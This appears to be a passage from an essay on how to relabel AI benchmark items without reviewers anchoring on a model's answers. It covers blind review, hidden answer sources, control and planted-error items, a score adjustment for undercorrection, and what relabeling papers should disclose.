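Hiding the model's answer makes sense if the reviewer can solve the problem without it, which is doubtful on many hard benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol scored between 79% and 95% on the six physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues corrected. Those scores depend partly on the reviews, but few physicists would do as well across so many subfields. The team matched each problem to an auditor with expertise in its subfield, but many other teams would struggle to find enough specialists.

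Models have also been more accurate than people at more ordinary checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had crowdworkers and an AI system with web search judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The system was right on 87.7% of them, individual workers on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several workers on 80.6%.

A reviewer working alone may miss a mistake that a worked solution would expose. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors wrote difficult questions with their own solutions, and five models then attempted each question. Many contributors revised their questions after reading the models' replies, and some revised their answers. Later, all contributors could see every question with the models' solutions, which in several cases led them to fix errors, some of them major.

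*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong AI answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and even less likely when they saw a complete one. It also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Checking a short proof may take less effort than solving the problem, but checking a long physical argument with one bad assumption probably doesn't.

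*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Another large analysis, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that the outcome depended on which was stronger. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

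In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). The experiments varied so much that these averages are a weak guide to any one task, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. But the agreement between the two analyses is notable because they share almost no studies.

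If the model is stronger than the reviewer, the most accurate policy may be to skip the review and accept the model's answers. That could be a sensible way to get answers, but the resulting labels can't be used to score the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, a model that is right 85% of the time disagrees with 230 labels. Accepting its answer on all 230 would give it a score of 100% and leave 150 wrong labels, up from 100. A model that is right 95% of the time would also score 100%, but would leave only 50 wrong labels.

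### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Reviewers can be useful without being more accurate than the model, but their judgments must be independent of it. Suppose that, on questions with four options, a reviewer is right 80% of the time and a model 85%, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

If the reviewer answers without seeing the model's answer, the reviewer and the model are both right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.20 × 0.15 / 3 = 1%. They agree on 69% of questions, and their shared answer is right on 68/69 of those. A reviewer who copies the model on a random half of the questions agrees with it more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

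| How the reviewer works | Questions on which reviewer and model agree | Chance that the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers blind | 69% | 98.6% |
| Copies the model half the time | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Always copies the model | 100% | 85% |

The reviewer who always copies has added nothing, since the model's answer was already right 85% of the time.

When a blind reviewer who is right only 60% of the time agrees with the model, the chance that the model's label is correct still rises to 96%. That is higher than the chance after agreement from an 80% reviewer who copies the model's answer half the time. This seems the best reply to the argument that the available expert is weaker than the model, because a weak independent check is worth more than a strong one that depends on the model's answer.

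The model is right much less often on disputed items, so copying its answer does more damage there. In the 1,000-item example, the model is right on 85 of the 230 disputed items. When a reviewer who is 80% accurate agrees with the model without having seen its answer, that answer is right about 88% of the time. If the reviewer copies the model half the time, the answers they agree on are right 50% of the time, and if the reviewer always copies, 37%.

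Real mistakes are not fully independent. If the reviewer and the model picked the same wrong option whenever both were wrong, the 98.6% in the table would fall to 95.8%. It would fall further if they also tended to get the same questions wrong.

Blind review also leaves more disagreements to settle, because the reviewer who is 80% accurate disagrees with the model on 31% of questions. On those questions, the model is right 55% of the time, the reviewer 39%, and neither 6%. Neither answer should therefore be accepted automatically. Once the reviewer has recorded their own answer, reading the model's argument could help them decide.

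### Answer first, then read the argument

In one procedure, reviewers answer each item themselves, and the software saves their answer before showing them the model's answer and argument. They then answer again, and the software saves that answer too. The first answers are evidence about the labels that is independent of the model, while the second can draw on information from the model. Comparing the two shows which answers reviewers changed after seeing the model's.

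Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Each item described a classroom situation and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason, each from four options. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One group answered before seeing an AI's recommendation and could then revise. Another saw the recommendation first. Half of the 12 recommendations contained a deliberate error.

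| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the AI's wrong answer completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI was wrong, the trainees who answered first did about as well as a third group who never saw any AI advice. When it was right, they seem to have lost little accuracy, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Seeing the advice second still turned a correct answer into a wrong one on about 10% of items with wrong advice, and a wrong answer into a correct one on about 20% of items with right advice. A relabeling team that saved both answers could send only the changed ones to somebody else for checking.

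Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can accept advice. They don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. The designs that reduced over-reliance most also frustrated people most.

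The main drawback of having reviewers answer before they see the model's answer is the time it takes them to solve the problem. That work can be useful in itself, since *Benchmarks in Leipzig* reports several cases in which contributors found a mistake in a question just by writing out the solution. When a full solution would take days, reviewers can commit to something smaller, such as an outline of the method and the assumptions the question needs.

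When a reviewer's answer differs from the model's, the team should ask for a sentence of explanation whether or not the reviewer switches. Beck and colleagues found that extra work discourages people from rejecting a suggestion.

Reviewers can also see the model's evidence without its conclusion. Jain and colleagues let the AI system decide the sentences it was confident about and gave people the other 280. On these, people were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%, so dividing the work raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the system had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing people the system's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on the system too much.

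For a benchmark item, the equivalent would be a theorem, clinical guideline or data table that the model used. The model still selects the evidence, so it still influences reviewers. In Jain and colleagues' study, the evidence stopped helping workers as they gained practice, and the kinds of help that revealed more began to do harm.

### Hide which answer is the model's

After answering blind, a reviewer may still defer to the model when comparing its answer with the reference label. The software can keep reviewers from knowingly deferring to the model by showing both answers in random order without their sources, as Northcutt and colleagues' software did.

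Random order matters because people read meaning into an item's position in a list. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of possible matches ranked by a program. When researchers shuffled the list, the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. People still favour the first item in a shuffled list, but this no longer gives the model's answer a consistent advantage.

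This procedure takes little effort but offers limited protection. If the reference solution is three terse lines and the model's is a page of tidy prose, any regular chatbot user will know which is which. An editor could put both into the same format. Seeing two candidates can also lead reviewers to overlook a third possibility, as when the crowdworkers accepted "scorpion" for a camel spider, so reviewers need an option to reject both and write their own answer.

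The people who settle disagreements between reviewers should also not know where each answer came from. Berzak and colleagues kept this information from their final judges, but that is impossible if the judges must give verdicts such as "model error", which require knowing which answer is the model's. It is better to have them mark which answers are correct. Software can then work out whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault.

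### Arguments for both sides

A reviewer who reads only the model's derivation sees an argument for only one of the labels. The obvious remedy is to also present an equally full argument for the reference label.

Recchia and colleagues had 192 crowdworkers answer hard two-option questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half of the workers read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. These workers were more accurate than the others when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

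The procedure may help more in relabeling than this result suggests, because it helps mainly when the model is wrong. GPT-4 was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, whereas the model in the 1,000-item example is wrong on 145 of the 230 disputed items. The procedure would have few chances to help in a queue like the physics audit's, where reviewers rarely found the model at fault.

In a debate between two AI systems, each can reply to the other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser. Debate led to better judgments overall. Among people sceptical of the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with the adviser, but the difference between the two final figures was not statistically significant.

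Replacing the human judge with a model would be risky. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4 judged claims, it became less accurate after reading either a debate or a single advocate. When the researchers prompted it to start from a correct or an incorrect belief, debate pushed it further towards that belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, corrected some of its mistaken starting beliefs.

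Someone also has to write the argument for the reference label. If a model writes it, the argument may be persuasive even when the label is wrong, and reviewers may then keep labels they should have changed.

### Extra items, extra people and extra models

Control items show how many faults reviewers find when no model has flagged a problem. In the bioengineering audit that mixed the 20 hardest questions with the 20 easiest, *BioEVAL* reports that 78% of the 122 votes on the easy questions were to leave them unchanged, compared with 36% of the 109 votes on the hard ones. If reviewers had also voted to change nearly all the easy questions, their votes on the hard ones would have been weak evidence of faults.

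*From Small to Large* audited medical exam questions using controls that a human team could copy, though its auditor was Claude Opus 5.5. The batch contained 445 questions on which leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve had solved. The auditor wasn't told which group a question came from or what any tested model had answered. It saw the reference label but had to choose its own answer before judging the label. Removing the 125 questions it faulted raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and hardly changed their ranking.

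Controls add to the work, and most of them will turn out to be correctly labeled. If reviewers see two rival answers for a disputed item but only one for a control, they can tell which is which, so each control needs a plausible wrong answer from another model beside its label.

Planted errors let the team estimate the undercorrection rate. Real mistakes by a current model make better test items than invented ones, since invented errors are often crude and reviewers catch crude errors much more easily. Reviewers should know that the batch contains test items, but not which ones. Knowing this will probably make them more careful throughout.

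A second blind reviewer protects against one person's mistakes. In *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions* (Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, 2018), four trained annotators marked side effects in drug labels without machine suggestions, to avoid bias. Two of them independently annotated each section and reconciled their differences, and all four settled any that remained. Agreement between annotators, measured by F1 score, rose from about 75% on the first 100 drug labels to about 85% on the rest. The annotators hadn't seen a program's output, so copying can't explain the rise. A second reviewer doubles the labor, so a relabeling team may prefer to use one only for proposed changes.

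The choice of which labels to review should not depend on a single model either. Suppose that in the 1,000-item example a second model, equally accurate but with independent mistakes, also flags labels, and people review every label that either model flags. The queue grows from 230 items to about 350, but the number of wrong labels that nobody reviews falls from five to fewer than one.

The benefit shrinks if the two models make the same mistakes, and choosing models from different companies may not prevent that. *BioEVAL* compared which questions 21 models got right and found three groups of models with similar patterns, plus several that fitted no group. A team could pick one model from each group. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to check whether models had really solved science problems or taken shortcuts, and never let a model audit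 its own solutions. The same rule would suit an AI-written preliminary review of a disputed label.

### Warnings, money and practice

Warning reviewers about anchoring is easy, but it doesn't seem to achieve much. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six analysts mark which of 13 topics appeared in school improvement plans. The analysts agreed with a language model's labels 54.6% of the time when they couldn't see them, 73.4% when they could, and 71.4% when they could but had been told to be sceptical because of anchoring. The warning therefore removed about two of the 19 points that seeing the labels had added.

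The analysts were also fastest with the warning, at 90 words per minute compared with 71 when they saw the labels without it. Akter and colleagues suggest that the analysts were still relying on the labels. But the analysts worked first without labels, then with them, and finally with both labels and the warning, so practice might explain the speed. Habits from the second stage may also have made the warning less effective. With only six analysts, the experiment can't show that warnings never work, but it gives no reason to rely on one.

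Paying reviewers for accuracy has also had mixed results, and it can't help a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a small bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. Earlier research they cite found that performance pay sometimes increased engagement and sometimes did nothing.

Practice is more promising, but the direct evidence concerns anchoring on earlier items rather than on a model's answer. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler studied people who rated how positive customer reviews were from 1 to 5. Very positive reviews at the start lowered later ratings, and very negative ones raised them. Three carefully chosen practice reviews cut the average error from 0.58 to 0.47, and three random ones cut it to 0.54.

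The chosen practice set began with a middling review, followed by a strongly negative one and then another middling one. By analogy, a reviewer's first few disputed items should include both right and wrong labels, so that the reviewer doesn't start by assuming that the model is always right. Nobody in that experiment saw an AI's labels, so this is a guess.

Feedback during practice may matter as much as the practice itself. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. When people learned whether their answers had been right, AI explanations were associated with teams that outperformed both the person and the AI alone. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with teams that did worse than the better of the two. The studies differed in many other ways, so the feedback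 may not be the cause. But practice items with known answers are easy to provide, and they give benchmark reviewers one of their few chances to learn that a convincing derivation was wrong.

### A plan for 230 flagged items

When these procedures are combined in the 1,000-item example, reviewers do a few practice items with feedback and then work through a shuffled batch of 370. They answer each item blind, then see two candidate answers with arguments, in random order and without being told where either answer came from.

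| Kind of item | Number | Two candidate answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 230 | The reference label and the model's answer | To correct the labels |
| Control | 100 | The reference label and another model's different answer | To find errors that the model shares with the labels |
| Planted error | 40 | A verified answer and a model's real mistake | To estimate the undercorrection rate |

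If answering an item takes 20 minutes and comparing the candidates takes five, the batch takes 154 hours. Reading both answers to the 230 flagged items would take 19 hours. Solving those items first adds 77 hours, and the controls and planted errors add 58. The plan takes about eight times as long as the quick review it replaces, mostly because people have to solve problems.

Review time varies widely between benchmarks. Jain and colleagues' workers checked about 25 sentences an hour, and at that rate 370 items would take about 15 hours. If each item were a hard mathematics problem that took three hours, the blind answers alone would take 1,110 hours. A team without that much time could ask for blind answers on a random third of the batch and use them to check the rest.

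Suppose reviewers accept eight of the 40 planted errors, an undercorrection rate of 20%. If they had chosen the same wrong answer on only three of the 40 when working blind, seeing the candidates would account for the other five. With only 40 items, the 95% confidence interval for the undercorrection rate runs from about 10% to 35%. With 160 planted errors and the same 20% rate, the interval would narrow to about 15–27%, but the review would take 50 more hours. Even if reviewers accepted none of the 40, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

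The undercorrection rate makes it possible to adjust the model's score. Let F be the number of flagged items, A the number on which reviewers sided with the model, and u the undercorrection rate. If reviewers accept all of the model's right answers, the number that it really got right is

right answers among flagged items = (A − uF) / (1 − u)

In the example, reviewers who accept 20% of wrong answers side with the model on 114 of the 230 disputed items. The formula gives (114 − 46) / 0.8 = 85, which is the true number of disputed items the model got right. The model also gets a point on each of the 770 undisputed items, so the adjustment lowers its score from 88.4% to 85.5%.

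| Undercorrection rate | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| 10.5% (lower end of the interval) | 87.0% |
| 20% (estimate) | 85.5% |
| 35% (upper end of the interval) | 82.2% |

So the result is a range of nearly five points, although the unadjusted score looks exact to a tenth of a point. If reviewers also reject a share o of the model's right answers, the denominator becomes 1 − u − o. Measuring o requires another set of test items, on which the label shown is known to be wrong and the model is right.

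The adjustment assumes that reviewers accept planted errors as often as real ones. They may accept planted errors less often, because a team can plant errors only where it is sure of the right answer, and those items are fairly easy to settle. In that case, the true undercorrection rate is higher than the estimate, and the adjusted score is still too high.

The controls check for the remaining error, items where the model and the reference label agree on a wrong answer. Only five of the 770 undisputed items are like this, so a random 100 will most likely contain one or none. If reviewers find none, up to about 3% of the undisputed labels could still be wrong, which is 23 items, or 2.3 points of the model's score. A hundred controls can therefore reveal a serious problem but can't rule out an error of that size.

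Adjusting the score doesn't repair the labels, because nobody knows which 29 of the 114 verdicts for the model are mistakes. The team could give those 114 items, along with the eight planted errors that reviewers accepted, to a second reviewer who answers blind. That would take about 41 hours, plus time for any control labels that the first reviewers marked wrong. A second reviewer who is right 80% of the time would confirm about 68 of the 85 correct changes and only two of the 29 mistakes. The other 44 items would go to an adjudicator who doesn't know the sources. This seems a better use of money than planting more errors, because it improves the benchmark as well as the estimate.

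### What a relabeling paper should disclose

Most of this information costs nothing to publish once a team has collected it. A paper that corrects a benchmark should give

- the models that disputed the labels, the rule for flagging an item, and any connection between the reviewers and a company whose models the benchmark tests
- what reviewers saw at each step, preferably with screenshots, and whether they used AI tools of their own
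- how many reviewers judged each item, what they knew about its subject, and how long they took
- every reviewer's answer before and after seeing the model's, or a plain statement that nobody answered blind
- the share of control items that reviewers wanted to change, beside the share of flagged items
- the number of planted errors and how many reviewers accepted, with a confidence interval and an account of where the errors came from
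- the old label, the new label and the reason for each change, including deleted items and the original wording of repaired ones
- scores on the original labels, the blind labels and the final labels, for the models that raised the flags and for at least one that didn't.

Ye and colleagues came close on several of these points. They released the recomputed labels from before and after the physicians' corrections, the data they used to choose cases for the physicians, and the raw output of their AI agents. Outsiders can therefore see what the physicians changed.

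Some teams can't publish their labels, because developers might train models on them. They could still publish the totals and give the item-by-item records to an outside group with no stake in any of the tested models. That group could then ask its own experts to answer a random sample of the changed items blind.
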